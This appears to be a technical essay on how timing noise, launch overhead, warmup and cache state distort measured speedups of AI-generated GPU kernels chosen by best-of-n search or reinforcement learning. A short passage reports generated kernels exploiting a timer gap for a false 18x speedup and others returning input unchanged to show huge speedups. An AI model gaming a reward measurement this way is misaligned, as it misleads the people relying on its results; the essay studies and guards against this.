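# Measurement noise and the winner's curse in choosing AI-generated GPU kernels by measured speed

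## What a measured speedup is and how a false one arises without cheating

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that does many calculations at once. A kernel is a program that runs on it and performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, or a few operations fused into one. Training or running a large AI model launches kernels over and over, so a faster kernel saves time and electricity on every run. Writing fast kernels takes experts a long time, and AI systems now do part of the work. A language model writes many versions, a test program (the harness) times each of them on a real GPU, and the fastest correct version is chosen. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *KREX* that users of their production platform submit over 300,000 kernel timing jobs a day.

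Many of these versions differ in speed by a few percent or not at all, and some run for only a few microseconds (millionths of a second). At that scale, two timings of the same code can differ by more than the true speeds of two different kernels. Picking the version with the best timing therefore tends to pick a lucky timing, and the recorded speedup is larger than the one users will get.

### How a GPU runs a kernel and how to time it

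When a program calls a kernel, the CPU, the computer's main processor, puts a request into a queue and carries on with the next line of the program, while the GPU works through the queue in order. Suppose a programmer reads the CPU's clock, calls the kernel and reads the clock again. As Atkins and MacLeod (2023) show in *How to Accurately Time CUDA Kernels in Pytorch*, the second reading comes as soon as the CPU has handed over the request, so the difference is only the time it took to launch the kernel. A kernel that runs for ten milliseconds can therefore look as quick as one that runs for ten microseconds. The *CUDA semantics* documentation for PyTorch, the software library in which many kernel benchmarks define their tasks, also warns that time measurements are not accurate without synchronisation.

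Synchronisation means making the CPU wait until the GPU has finished before it reads the clock the second time. The result then covers the whole call, including the Python code, the launch, the GPU's work and the wait. The alternative is to use a pair of CUDA events (CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for GPU programming). These are markers placed in the GPU's queue before and after the kernel, and the GPU records the time when it reaches each one. This leaves out most of the CPU's share, but MLC's *Measuring and Analyzing GPU Kernel Performance* explains that if the GPU reaches the first event before the CPU has submitted the kernel, the interval includes the idle gap. On a very short kernel, this launch overhead can be a large part of the measured time.

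### Baseline, candidate and speedup

The existing implementation is the baseline, the AI-generated version on trial is the candidate, and

speedup = baseline time / candidate time.

A speedup of 1 means equal speed, 2 means the candidate takes half the time, and 0.8 means it takes a quarter longer.

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) set a pattern that much later work follows. In each of its 250 tasks, a language model is given a piece of PyTorch code, the baseline, and has to write a faster replacement that produces the same outputs. The benchmark's harness times both programs the same way. It keeps other programs off the GPU, runs the code three times untimed as a warmup to get one-time costs out of the way, then times 100 runs with CUDA events and takes the mean. The speedup is the baseline's mean time divided by the replacement's, so 2 milliseconds against 1 gives a speedup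 of 2. The benchmark's main metric, fast_p, is the share of tasks for which the model's kernel is correct and has a speedup above p, usually with p = 1.

Ouyang and colleagues report that the standard deviation of the timings stayed below 3% of the mean. This is reassuring about their own machine, but the same protocol could mislead on a less stable one, because a single slow run can shift the mean considerably. In an invented example, a kernel takes 5 microseconds, and a delay in the machine adds 100 microseconds to one of the hundred runs. The mean rises from 5 to 6 microseconds. If the delay affects only the baseline, an identical candidate gets a measured speedup of 1.2.

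A median would barely have moved, and several later harnesses use one. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) divides the median of 120 baseline timings by the candidate's median. *CUDA-L1* (2025) runs the baseline and candidate together in each round and computes a ratio, then averages the ratios within seven groups and reports the median of those averages. All three call the result a speedup, but they can give different numbers on the same noisy data.

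### What happens when speed decides

For one candidate, random error is about as likely to hurt as to flatter. The trouble starts when somebody uses the measurement to choose.

The simplest procedure is best-of-n: generate n candidates and keep the one with the best measurement. Ouyang and colleagues drew up to 100 samples per task and counted a task as solved if at least one sample was correct and beat the baseline. On their second difficulty level, this raised the share of tasks solved by the model DeepSeek-V3 from 4% to 37%. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports the fastest correct kernel out of five. The other common procedure is iterative search, which *AutoTuneBench* (Chen, 2026) describes as a loop of "propose, measure, and keep". Each kept version becomes the starting point for the next. Some evaluations combine the two procedures. *Kevin* (Baronio,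 Marsella and colleagues, 2025) used 16 parallel attempts of 8 rounds each and reported the fastest kernel found, selected from as many as 128.

Much of the gain from extra attempts is real, since many first attempts fail to run or compute the wrong thing. But the rule also biases the measured speedup upward, even when no candidate is faster than the baseline. Suppose that ten candidates are all exact copies of the baseline, that the baseline's time is known exactly, and that independent noise makes each copy equally likely to be measured as faster or slower than the baseline. The chance that at least one of the ten shows a speedup above 1 is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%, and the rule for p = 1 would count this as a success. The upward bias in the winner's measured speedup is called the winner's curse, and its size depends on the noise and on n.

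Reinforcement learning instead uses measured speed to compute a reward for each kernel, and training adjusts the model to produce high-reward kernels more often. Baronio and colleagues give a correct kernel a reward of 0.3 plus its measured speedup and an incorrect one zero, so a lucky timing that adds 0.1 to the measured speedup raises the reward as much as better code that adds 0.1. *CUDA-L1* uses the measured speedup as the reward and also includes it in later prompts, next to the code it was measured on, with an instruction to work out why some versions were faster than others. If the gap between two versions was luck, the model is asked to explain a difference that the code didn't cause, and it will probably give an explanation anyway.

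### Noise, systematic error and manipulation

Random noise is the variation between repeated timings of the same code that averages out over independent repeats. *CUDA-L1* reports enough of this noise in the timings of identical implementations to make training less stable.

Systematic error favours one side of a comparison and does not average out. *What Irregularity Costs* (2026) reports that a GPU's clock rose from 1,575 to 2,842 MHz during one session. If a harness timed all of the baseline runs before all of the candidate runs, that change would make the candidate look 1.8 times as fast as it should, for code whose speed follows the clock. More repeats in the same order would only make the wrong result look more certain.

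Sharing a GPU with other programs has a similar effect. Feng and colleagues followed an AI agent that had produced several candidates of similar speed for one kernel. With the GPU to themselves, the fastest took 49.0 microseconds and the second fastest 50.3. With 64 agents sharing GPUs without protection, the first measured 53.9 and the second 49.3, so an agent relying on those timings would have kept the slower kernel. Six of the ten pairwise rankings flipped, while a second undisturbed run reproduced the original order. Competing work tends to lengthen the timings, so repeating them under the same load does not recover the true ones.

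Statistical error bars do not cover this kind of problem. In the experiments in *SANTA++* (2026), a method for speeding up part of a language model, two system clocks disagreed by 2.0 to 2.35% over the full runs. The paper notes that its confidence intervals, computed by resampling the timings, do not include this possible error. An error of that size hardly matters for a measured speedup of 1.4 but matters a good deal for one of 1.02.

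Systematic error can also make the candidate look slower than it is. In *Where Did My Microseconds Go?*, Arellano describes a harness that timed the baseline, spent about 30 seconds compiling the candidate, and then timed the candidate. During compilation, the operating system moved the process to another CPU core, whose cache held none of the data needed to launch kernels. Without a new warmup, the candidate took 23.64 microseconds against the baseline's 16.39, apparently 44% slower. After ten warmup runs it took 18.45, or 13% slower. The post's text calls the warmed-up candidate 12% faster, but its own timings contradict this. Arellano calls the problem a "benchmark blind spot", since "no model is gaming anything".

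Such mistakes are not rare. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) counts ten measurement errors in 19 experiments, not all of them in timing, and each led to a confident wrong conclusion before someone caught it. Two of the ten hid real results, and the paper describes errors in this field as symmetric. The errors may well be symmetric, but selection is not, because a search keeps the candidates that errors made look fast and discards those that errors made look slow.

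Deliberate manipulation of the timer is a separate problem from measurement noise. Early in the training behind *CUDA-L1*, 82 of 250 generated kernels exploited a gap in what the timer covered, which produced a false overall speedup of 18x. Changing the harness to wait for all of the GPU's work before stopping the clock fixed this, but it does not reduce noise.

Timing a kernel again helps identify the cause of a false speedup. Extra speed that came from random noise mostly disappears when the same harness times the same kernel again. A systematic error recurs until someone changes the conditions that caused it, such as the running order or the other programs on the machine. A kernel that exploits the timer keeps its false advantage wherever that timer is used.

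The size of a speedup is a weaker clue. Chen has the harness set aside any speedup above 10× for a human to inspect, and this caught two candidates with apparent speedups of 61,000× that returned their input unchanged. The check would miss a false gain of 4%. A large speedup also doesn't prove cheating. *CUDA-L1* reports that occasional "spurious large speedups due to GPU turbulence" remained despite many precautions.

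Choosing the kernel with the highest measured speedup favours lucky timings, even if no model intends to cheat. For someone designing a reward, this is still the familiar failure in which the score rises but the thing it stands for does not. Chen argues that an agent learns to produce whatever the measurement rewards, defects included. This seems right for errors that depend on the code. If a timer misses part of the work, it does so every time, so a model can learn to exploit the error with or without anything like an intention to deceive. Pure luck is different because it changes each time the same code is timed, which leaves nothing stable to learn. It still harms training by obscuring real differences in speed and by rewarding whatever features the lucky kernels happened to have. In *CUDA Agent* (2026), rewarding the raw speedup gave weaker results than rewarding a few fixed milestones.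 The paper gives noisy run-time ratios as a reason, though the comparison does not separate noise from the other differences between the two rewards.

### Why small kernels are the hard case

Timing errors tend to be proportionally larger for short kernels, because many disturbances in a computer do not shrink with the kernel's running time. An error of 1 microsecond is 20% of the running time of a 5-microsecond kernel and 0.02% of that of a 5-millisecond kernel.

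Feng and colleagues measured repeat variation by running the same timing jobs twice on otherwise idle GPUs. On an NVIDIA H20, 5% of repeat timings were at least 0.9% longer than the first for kernels over 1 millisecond, and at least 12.1% longer for kernels under 0.1 milliseconds. On an AMD MI308X, the two figures were 3.2% and 7.6%. When an agent compares short candidates that differ by 2 or 3%, the difference is therefore well within ordinary repeat variation. *OptiML* (2026) names such comparisons as a way its own search can go wrong.

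### Deciding what to measure

"The speed of a kernel" can mean several things, so the harness has to define the quantity before measuring it. Two definitions chosen in good faith can give very different speedups, even with perfect timing.

A measured speedup depends on how much of the work is timed. MLC measured a matrix multiplication followed by a simple second step on an NVIDIA B200. The whole operation took about 105.2 microseconds, including about 11.7 for the second step's kernel. If a candidate halved that kernel's time and changed nothing else, its speedup would be 2 on the kernel alone and 1.06 on the whole operation.

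Including CPU overhead in the measurement also changes the ratio. If a candidate cuts the GPU's work from 10 microseconds to 5 and each call also has 10 microseconds of overhead, the speedup for the whole call is 20/15, or 1.33, rather than 2 (again invented numbers). Overhead can also make the speedup look too large when the candidate takes less time to launch. *Ask, Don't Equip* warns that on its shortest kernels the reported ratios overstate the gain in the kernel itself. Timing methods can differ even within one benchmark. According to AMD's *Performance measurement methodology in AgentKernelArena*, the harness times some tasks by replaying a recorded batch of launches, which removes most of the launch overhead, and others with a pair of events around 100 ordinary runs.

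The state of the cache also affects the measured speedup. A GPU keeps recently used data in a fast memory called the L2 cache. When a harness runs a kernel repeatedly on the same inputs, the data may already be there (a warm cache), whereas in a real program other work may have pushed it out (a cold cache). Chen timed candidates for three published kernels both ways. With a warm cache, the five speedups ranged from 0.87 to 1.53 in the paper's table, although a figure caption gives the maximum as 1.44. With the cache flushed before each run, all five fell between 0.93 and 1.07. Neither set is wrong, and MLC advises choosing the condition that resembles the program in which the kernel will run.

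A GPU raises its clock speed when it has power and cooling to spare (boost) and lowers it when it does not (throttling). A short test on a cool chip may therefore show peak speed, while a job that runs for days gets the sustained speed. The measured speedup of one kernel over another can also change, because a kernel that mostly waits for memory gains less from a faster clock than one that mostly calculates.

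A measured speedup also depends on the baseline. Chen's best kernel for one task has a speedup of 10.6 over a naive first draft but 2.03 over the version the search actually started from. Zhang and colleagues found that a more realistic baseline, together with stricter correctness tests, lowered the best model's average speedup from 1.43 to 0.88. The choice of baseline can matter most for small kernels. On the easiest level of the benchmark by Ouyang and colleagues, kernels from the model DeepSeek-R1 beat PyTorch's default mode on 12% of tasks and its compiled mode on 38%. The compiled mode is usually faster than the default on larger tasks, but it adds a fixed overhead to every call, and on a small kernel that overhead is enough to make the candidate faster by comparison.

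## Timing kernels that run for only a few microseconds

Launching a kernel takes time in every PyTorch mode. For a kernel that runs for only a few microseconds, the launch can take longer than the GPU's work, and how much of the launch time is included in the measurement depends on the timer.

### From the Python line to the end of the GPU's work

When a program asks PyTorch to multiply two matrices, Python passes the request to PyTorch's C++ code, which checks the inputs and picks an implementation. The CUDA driver then packages the work as a command and sends it to the GPU, which schedules and runs the kernel. NVIDIA's introduction to CUDA graphs gives typical times for the steps before the kernel starts: 10 to 100 microseconds for crossing between Python and C++, 5 to 20 for checking the inputs and picking an implementation, 5 to 15 in the driver, and 1 to 5 for submission to the hardware.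 Lean code can take much less time. In *Four Counter-Intuitive Lessons from Deep-Diving GPU Kernel Dispatch Overhead*, a blog post about one session on an NVIDIA B200, dogacel reports about 5.4 microseconds of total CPU work for a kernel that runs for about 24.

Common timers start and stop at different points along this path. In an invented example, the CPU starts on the Python line at time 0 and submits the kernel at 12 microseconds. The command takes 2 microseconds to reach the GPU, the kernel runs from 14 to 19 microseconds, and the CPU detects at 22 microseconds that the GPU has finished.

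| Timer | What it covers | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| CPU clock with synchronisation | Python, launch, kernel and the CPU's wait (0 to 22) | 22 µs |
| Pair of CUDA events, GPU idle beforehand | Idle time until the kernel arrives, then the kernel (2 to 19) | 17 µs |
| Pair of CUDA events, GPU busy beforehand | The kernel and a very short gap | just over 5 µs |
| CUPTI activity record | The kernel alone (14 to 19) | 5 µs |
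| Replay of a CUDA graph with 100 copies of the kernel | 100 kernels with gaps of 1 µs, divided by 100 | about 6 µs |

The first event reading includes the idle gap because the CPU submits the first event just before the Python line, and an idle GPU reaches that event at time 2. If earlier work keeps the GPU busy until the CPU has submitted both events and the kernel, the GPU processes all three without idling between them. NVIDIA's *6.15. Event Management* also warns that in a program with several streams (separate queues of GPU work), other operations can run between the two events and lengthen the measured time.

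CUPTI, the CUDA Profiling Tools Interface, records when each kernel starts and ends on the GPU. The documentation of FlashInfer, a library of kernels for running language models, describes this as the most accurate way to time a kernel. If a machine doesn't have a recent enough version of CUPTI, FlashInfer's timing function gives a warning and falls back to graphs or events, so the same script can use different timing methods on different machines.

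Profiling can also slow down the program under test. dogacel found that having CUPTI's Python package installed added work to every CUDA call. Removing it cut the optimised kernel's time by about 15%, from 27.0 to 22.9 microseconds. The PyTorch baseline's time fell by about 28%, because the baseline makes many more calls. These figures imply that the package had inflated the speedup by about 18%, though part of the change came from a different PyTorch version. NVIDIA's notes for CUDA 12.8 describe an experimental mode that takes kernel timestamps in hardware, with minimal overhead.

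A CUDA graph records a sequence of kernels and memory operations, which the driver prepares once and the program can then replay with a single launch. NVIDIA says that with its Ampere GPUs, the CPU takes about 2.5 microseconds plus 1 nanosecond per kernel to replay a simple chain, or about 0.026 microseconds per kernel for a chain of 100. The GPU still needs time to get from one kernel to the next. On a personal blog, mohakchugh reports that an empty kernel on an H100 takes about 2.1 microseconds with ordinary launches and 1.3 in a graph. Timing a kernel by graph replay therefore gives a result somewhat longer than the kernel's own running time.

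### How launch overhead hides and creates differences

When a program calls a kernel many times in a row, the CPU and the GPU work in parallel, and the slower of the two sets the pace:

time per call ≈ max(CPU time to launch, GPU time to run).

NVIDIA gives the example of a launch call that takes 10 microseconds, which limits a program to 100,000 kernels per second, however short the kernels are. At that rate, a 6-microsecond baseline and a 3-microsecond candidate both appear to take 10 microseconds, so the measured speedup is 1 when the true speedup is 2. Any remaining difference comes from jitter, the small variations in how long the CPU takes. If the launch time varies between 9.5 and 10.5 microseconds, the measured speedup can range from 0.90 to 1.11, and a search that keeps the best of many candidates favors those that were timed when the CPU was fast.

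Launch overhead can also make two kernels' measured times differ when the GPU spends equally long on both. *TaxBreak* (Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) splits the CPU's work for each kernel into time in Python and PyTorch, time in a vendor library such as cuBLAS, and the launch itself. Only some kernels go through a library, which has to choose an algorithm and set up its inputs. An AI-written kernel that replaces a library call skips that step, so it may look faster on a small problem even if the GPU takes just as long.

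The measured time also depends on the CPU. For the workloads in *TaxBreak* that were limited by kernel launches, a faster CPU cut the overhead by 10 to 29% and total time by up to 14%, even with a slower-clocked GPU. To tell whether the CPU or the GPU is the limit, the paper proposes an index that divides the GPU's working time by the sum of that time and the CPU's launch time. A kernel with 5 microseconds of GPU work and 15 of CPU work has an index of 0.25. If the timer includes the launch, comparing the speeds of such kernels would mostly mean comparing their CPU code.

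*What Irregularity Costs* compares the same program in three languages. With 20,000 data points, one of its kernels runs for a few microseconds, and the Rust version took 3.34 times as long as the CUDA C++ version. With 1.28 million points, the ratio was 1.21. The absolute difference stayed roughly constant while the work grew 64-fold, which the paper attributes to a fixed overhead per launch. Anyone who had benchmarked only the smallest case would have concluded that Rust made the kernel three times slower.

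The fixed cost can also change over time. In *Successive kernels switch latency*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that the average gap between kernels on an A100 rose from about 1 to 2.6 microseconds after an upgrade of the driver and CUDA toolkit. For a 5-microsecond kernel, this would add 27% to the time per call, which is more than many candidates save. Although this is only one user's report, it is a good reason not to compare a new candidate with a baseline time saved before an upgrade.

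A quick check is to time an empty kernel with the same harness. Vellaisamy and colleagues use an empty kernel to measure the minimum time a launch takes. If a candidate takes hardly longer than the empty kernel, the measurement gives little information about the candidate's own speed.

### Fusion with and without CUDA graphs

Many candidates get their speedup by fusing several kernels into one, and the size of that speedup depends on how the final program launches its kernels. In a hypothetical example, the baseline is a chain of three 2-microsecond kernels, and the fused candidate does the same work in one 6-microsecond kernel. If every launch takes the CPU 8 microseconds, the baseline takes 24 microseconds per operation and the candidate takes 8, a speedup of 3. In a CUDA graph with 1 microsecond of GPU overhead per kernel, the times are 9 and 7 microseconds, a speedup of 1.29. Adding up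 the kernel durations from CUPTI gives 6 microseconds for both, which shows no speedup because the sum leaves out the gaps between kernels that fusion removes.

The speedup of 3 is real for a program that launches kernels one at a time, but most of it disappears in a program that uses graphs. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that turning on CUDA graphs made each text-generation step of a 7-billion-parameter language model 1.259 times as fast on an H100, with the kernels unchanged. This removed 3.05 milliseconds of overhead, about a fifth of the step. If a fused kernel is tested without graphs, its measured speedup could include part of that saving, which a deployment that already uses graphs would not gain.

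Both situations can occur in the same deployment. According to *CoRun* (2026), serving systems commonly use graphs for decode, when the model generates one token at a time, and ordinary launches for prefill, when it processes a prompt. Prompt lengths vary too much for a system to record a graph for each length.

Fusion can still help under graphs. *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* (2026) finds that, in models that control robots, automatic fusion cut the number of kernels by a factor of 1.9 to 2.8 and gave further speedups on top of graphs. The paper cautions that these speedups may come from fewer launches as much as from less memory traffic. A stronger case comes from particle physics. In *New GPU developments in the Madgraph CUDACPP plugin* (2025), the developer hoped for a large gain from moving a long chain of small kernels, 1,240 for one physics process, into a CUDA graph. The result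 was still much slower than a single combined kernel. Timing both versions in the deployment's launch mode is the only way to know how much of a fusion gain will survive.

### Timer resolution

NVIDIA's runtime documentation says that the function for reading the time between two events has "a resolution of around 0.5 microseconds". At that resolution, readings for a 2-microsecond kernel move in steps of about 25%, such as from 2.0 to 2.5 microseconds, so a single reading cannot show that a candidate is 5% faster.

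Some GPUs record event times in finer steps. MLC published event timings of 103.136, 105.152 and 131.200 microseconds from a B200. All three are multiples of 0.032, which suggests a step of 32 nanoseconds, or 1.6% of the runtime of a 2-microsecond kernel. On any other machine, the smallest gap between distinct readings roughly indicates the step.

Timing many launches in one window reduces the effect of the timer's tick. If a pair of events brackets 100 launches of the 2-microsecond kernel, the total is about 200 microseconds. A 0.5-microsecond tick is then 0.25% of the total, or 0.005 microseconds per launch.

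Averaging 100 single readings works less well, and sometimes not at all. If a kernel's true time is 2.2 microseconds and each run starts at a random point within a tick, 60% of the readings are 2.0 and 40% are 2.5, so their mean approaches 2.2. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of readings, and after 100 readings it is typically about 0.025 microseconds, or 1.1%. If every run starts at the same point within a tick, every reading is the same, and averaging them doesn't reduce the error.

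A median of single readings can mislead even when the starting points are random. For the 2.2-microsecond kernel, the median settles at 2.0 microseconds, but for a 2.3-microsecond kernel, 60% of the readings are 2.5, so the median settles there. A true speedup of 1.05 then measures as 1.25. Taking the median over whole windows avoids this, as MLC's example code does with five windows of 100 calls each.

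When a timing window covers many launches, the CPU must launch the kernel fast enough to keep the GPU busy. Otherwise, the window measures launch time instead of the kernel's run time. Repeated calls may also run faster because their data is already in the cache. Every launch must also do the same work. One kernel in *What Irregularity Costs* fills an empty hash table, so the harness gives each launch a fresh table. A second launch on the same table would only look up entries that already exist.

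That harness uses windows mainly because of a problem on the CPU side. When the CPU waits for a kernel, the driver checks continuously for a short while whether the GPU has finished, then puts the waiting thread to sleep. The operating system needs roughly 130 microseconds to wake it. This delay affected the three languages unequally because each does a different amount of CPU work after submitting its kernel. One language showed a spurious fourfold tail of slow readings, although the kernel's own run time was flat in a separate test.

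Averaging over many launches reduces the error from the CPU's wakeup delay. A 130-microsecond delay spread over 100 launches still adds 1.3 microseconds to each, which is 26% of a 5-microsecond kernel. Reducing the error to 1% takes 2,600 launches. CUDA events avoid the problem because the GPU records the end time before the CPU wakes up.

### Protocols for short kernels

CUDA events can also give inaccurate times if Python submits them late. Menlo's *How we (try to) benchmark GPU kernels accurately*, on the website of Jan, an open-source AI assistant, describes an example. Menlo first used do_bench, the timing function of Triton, a Python-based language for writing kernels. This function warms up, flushes the cache and uses events, but it reported 103.9 microseconds for a small matrix multiplication that NVIDIA's profiler timed at 71.36. The GPU had finished the kernel before Python submitted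 the second event, so the measured interval included the wait. Slow Python code can therefore distort event timings even for kernels that run much longer than a few microseconds.

To fix this, the team put a large, untimed matrix multiplication before the timed kernel, which gave the CPU time to submit the kernel and both events while the GPU was busy. The team also ran the function on five copies of the data to lengthen the interval. After further adjustments for clock speed, the timings for a much larger multiplication came within 10 microseconds of the profiler's. A 10-microsecond difference is about 2% of that multiplication's running time of roughly 550 microseconds, but it would be twice the running time of a 5-microsecond kernel.

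FlashInfer's documentation recommends events for timing kernels whose launch overhead is negligible next to their running time, and CUDA graphs where launch latency matters. The library's graph timer records 10 calls by default, replays them and divides the time by 10, though users can raise the number. Ten may be too few for very short kernels. If a replay launch of 2.5 microseconds fell entirely within the timed interval, it would add 0.25 microseconds per call, an eighth of the running time of a 2-microsecond kernel. The library's general timing function uses the event timer unless users turn on graphs or CUPTI.

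AgentKernelArena, AMD's harness for AI-written kernels, chooses the number of copies based on how long the kernel takes. According to AMD's documentation, for Triton tasks the harness does 10 warmup runs, then builds a graph with enough copies of the kernel to make one replay last about 1 millisecond, up to a set maximum. It replays the graph 100 times, divides each time by the number of copies and reports the average. A 5-microsecond kernel needs about 200 copies, so a timer tick of 0.5 microseconds is 0.05% of the replay time.

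If the harness cannot record the graph, it falls back to timing single calls with events. This is a sensible way to get a result, but it can make a comparison misleading if only one side falls back. In the invented example at the start of this section, the same kernel measured 17 microseconds with events on an idle GPU and 6 with a graph. If the harness timed the baseline with events and an identical copy with a graph, the copy would appear 2.8 times as fast. AMD's harness records which method it used for each side, and its documentation advises treating the speedup as suspect if the methods differ. When the speedup is used as a reward or in an automatic search, rejecting the measurement would be safer than flagging it.

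A study can time different kernels with different methods, as long as each comparison uses only one method. *X-Stage* (2026) times one attention kernel with ordinary events and another by graph replay, because launching the second from Python takes about as long as the GPU's work on short inputs.

### Relative noise and the size of the problem

A suitable timer does not remove all of the extra relative noise of short kernels. In *Autotuning GPU Thread Block Sizes for Large-Scale Stencil Applications*, Nava Garcia and Reguly (2026) ran 459 scientific kernels on up to five types of GPU, with five repeats of each configuration. They measure noise as the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) and report that it can be large for short kernels, because launching, synchronisation, scheduling and the timer's resolution account for more of the measured time. This agrees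 with the repeat timings by Feng and colleagues but is weaker evidence. The text gives no noise figures by duration, and the plot uses each kernel's total time over all its launches, so a long kernel that runs only once can count as short. The noise also varied with the GPU and input shape.

Such noise may also have affected the search in the same experiments. The tuner tries different ways of dividing a kernel's work among GPU threads, times each setting once and keeps the fastest. The default setting is always among those it tries, so with perfect timings and unchanging conditions the chosen setting should never be slower than the default. In 72 of 995 cases, the chosen setting brought no improvement. The paper does not report how many of these cases were due to noise, but it proposes repeating measurements in future work to weed out settings that only seemed best by chance.

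CUDA graphs can reduce the noise as well as the overhead. NVIDIA's *Quantitative Benefits* gives a typical coefficient of variation between runs of 3 to 10% without graphs and below 1 to 2% with them, because the CPU has less to do during a replay. These are rules of thumb for whole workloads, and the page gives no supporting data.

*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford Scaling Intelligence, reports that dozens of problems on the benchmark's first two levels ran in microseconds on an H100, so launch overhead could mask the difference between a naive kernel and a good one. The maintainers enlarged the problems on those levels to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. ReLU went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds, and a sum went from 0.0148 to 5.41 milliseconds. An overhead of 10 microseconds would be 77% of the old ReLU time and 0.14% of the new one.

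Enlarging the problems is a good solution for a benchmark, which can choose its problems. It does not help someone who needs a fast kernel for small inputs, such as those in single-token decoding. The larger problem may not fit in the cache and may favour a different design, so the fastest kernel on a 7-millisecond problem may not be the fastest on a 13-microsecond one. Scores on the resized problems are also not directly comparable with those in the original KernelBench paper.

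For kernels that have to stay small, the remaining choice is how to time them. The boundaries in the following table are rough estimates that assume a timer tick of 0.5 microseconds and gaps of about 10 microseconds between launches. Slower Python code would raise these boundaries.

| Running time of the kernel | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 µs | Graph replay lasting about 1 ms, or CUPTI for the kernel alone | Launching can take longer than the kernel, and one tick is at least 5% of a single reading |
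| 10 to 100 µs | Graph replay, or events around many calls with the GPU kept busy beforehand | Python may submit the second event too late, as Menlo found |
| 0.1 to 1 ms | Events, with untimed work in front | A gap of 10 µs is still 1 to 10% of the time |
| Over 1 ms | Events around each call | Launch gaps are usually below 1%, so other errors matter more |
| Any, when one kernel replaces several | The launch mode of the final program, with the whole operation inside the interval | Ordinary launches can overstate the gain for a program that uses graphs |
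| Any, when the delay of a single call matters | CPU clock with synchronisation | Thread wakeups can add about 130 µs, as in *What Irregularity Costs* |

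## Warming up the machine and controlling what is in the cache

Even with a suitable timer, the measured time depends on the state of the machine. The first runs of a kernel are usually slower than later ones because they include one-time overhead. Later runs can be faster than the kernel would be in a real program because its data is already in the GPU's L2 cache. Harnesses handle the first problem with untimed warmup runs and the second by controlling what the cache holds before each timed run.

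### One-time costs in the first runs

Menlo reproduces two timings of the same batched matrix multiplication from a PyTorch tutorial. The first was 2,775.5 microseconds and the second was 22.4. Most of the extra time was spent loading kernels from NVIDIA's cuBLAS library. A harness that used the first timing for the baseline and the second for an identical candidate would report a speedup of 124, or 0.008 if the timings were swapped.

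Compilation can take far longer than loading. Triton compiles a kernel when a program first calls it. Hochgraf's *Towards Cost-Efficient Autotuners for Machine Learning Systems* lists compile times of 0.42 to 2.64 seconds for variants of one matrix multiplication. If the first of 100 timed runs included compilation, even the shortest of these times would add 4.2 milliseconds to the average.

A CUDA program can also compile unexpectedly when it loads, if its file has no machine code for the GPU in use. The driver then compiles that code from an intermediate form. Fiser and Jodłowski explain in *Best Practices When Benchmarking CUDA Applications* that the driver saves the result on disk, so the same script can start faster the second time. They recommend building the file for the right GPU in advance.

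Atkins and MacLeod list several more reasons that early runs in PyTorch can be slow. Its compiler may optimise the code only after it has seen the first few inputs, so a single warmup run may not be enough. PyTorch also requests GPU memory in the first runs and keeps it for reuse. An optional setting makes PyTorch time several convolution algorithms for each new input shape and pick the fastest. If the warmup uses a different shape, that search will happen during the timed runs. Each candidate therefore needs its own warmup, on the same shapes as the timed runs.

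One-time delays that add E microseconds to N timed runs of a t-microsecond kernel raise its mean time by a fraction E/(N × t). For example, a one-time delay of 2,000 microseconds doubles the mean of a 20-microsecond kernel over 100 runs to 40 microseconds. An identical candidate would then have a measured speedup of 2 if only the baseline were delayed, or 0.5 if only the candidate were. Reducing the error to 1% would take 10,000 timed runs, whereas one warmup run removes it. Using the median would also remove the effect of a single slow run, but not of a slow start that covers more than half of the runs.

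Warmup also gives the GPU's clock time to settle, but the clock can drop if the GPU then sits idle. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* describes a hand-written timing loop that paused between trials. The pauses let the clock drop, which led the researchers to retract a real speedup.

### When compilation moves the process to another core

Warming up the baseline doesn't help the candidate if something disturbs the machine between the two timings. In Arellano's case, Linux moved the process to another CPU core while the candidate was compiling, and that core had to fetch the data for launching kernels from main memory.

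The candidate's first timing was 23.64 microseconds, 28% above the 18.45 microseconds it reached after ten warmup runs. The timing was still 18.45 microseconds after 100 warmup runs, so ten were enough.

To test the explanation, Arellano pinned the process to one core during compilation. Without warmup, the candidate then took 18.89 microseconds, only 2% above its steady time. This is good evidence that the move between cores caused most of the delay, because the process still compiled and loaded the same code.

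The delay varied widely. A second table in the post gives 36.07 microseconds without pinning or warmup, nearly twice the steady time, and 19.34 with pinning. The post also says that loading several compiled kernels makes the effect worse, but its test with two gave 19.20 microseconds, only 4% above the steady time. Without warmup, a search that compiles each candidate before timing it would add anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% to the measured time, and candidates with a small delay would have an advantage unrelated to their code.

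Arellano's harness already used 500 warmup runs, so its published results were probably unaffected. The harness now also pins the process to one core during compilation and uses 5,000 warmup runs. That is far more than needed, judging by the post's data, but 5,000 runs of this kernel take less than a tenth of a second, while compilation takes about 30 seconds. The published code unpins the process when compilation ends, so Linux could still move it to another core during timing. Keeping it pinned through the last timed run would prevent that.

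On a machine with more than one CPU, the core that the process runs on also affects the measured time. Fiser and Jodłowski timed launches of an empty kernel on an NVIDIA server with two CPUs. After they stabilised the CPU's clock, a launch took 2.61 microseconds with a relative standard deviation of 3%. Binding the process and its memory to the CPU nearest the GPU reduced these to 2.47 microseconds and 1%.

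### How repeated runs fill the L2 cache

The first time a kernel reads a piece of data, the data comes from main memory and a copy stays in the L2 cache until other data displaces it. If a harness runs a kernel 100 times on the same 1 MB of input, the kernel may therefore read the input from main memory on the first run and from the cache on the other 99.

Mao (2025), in *CUDA Performance Hot VS Cold Measurement*, measured the effect of cache state with a kernel that copies 3 MB of data on an NVIDIA RTX 3090. The input and output together take up 6 MB, exactly the size of the card's cache. The kernel took 9.5 microseconds with a warm cache and 14.1 with a cold one, so the warm cache alone made the same code appear 1.48 times as fast. The ratio for the kernel's own work may be larger, because the timing loop lets the GPU go idle before each run, so both times could include a launch gap.

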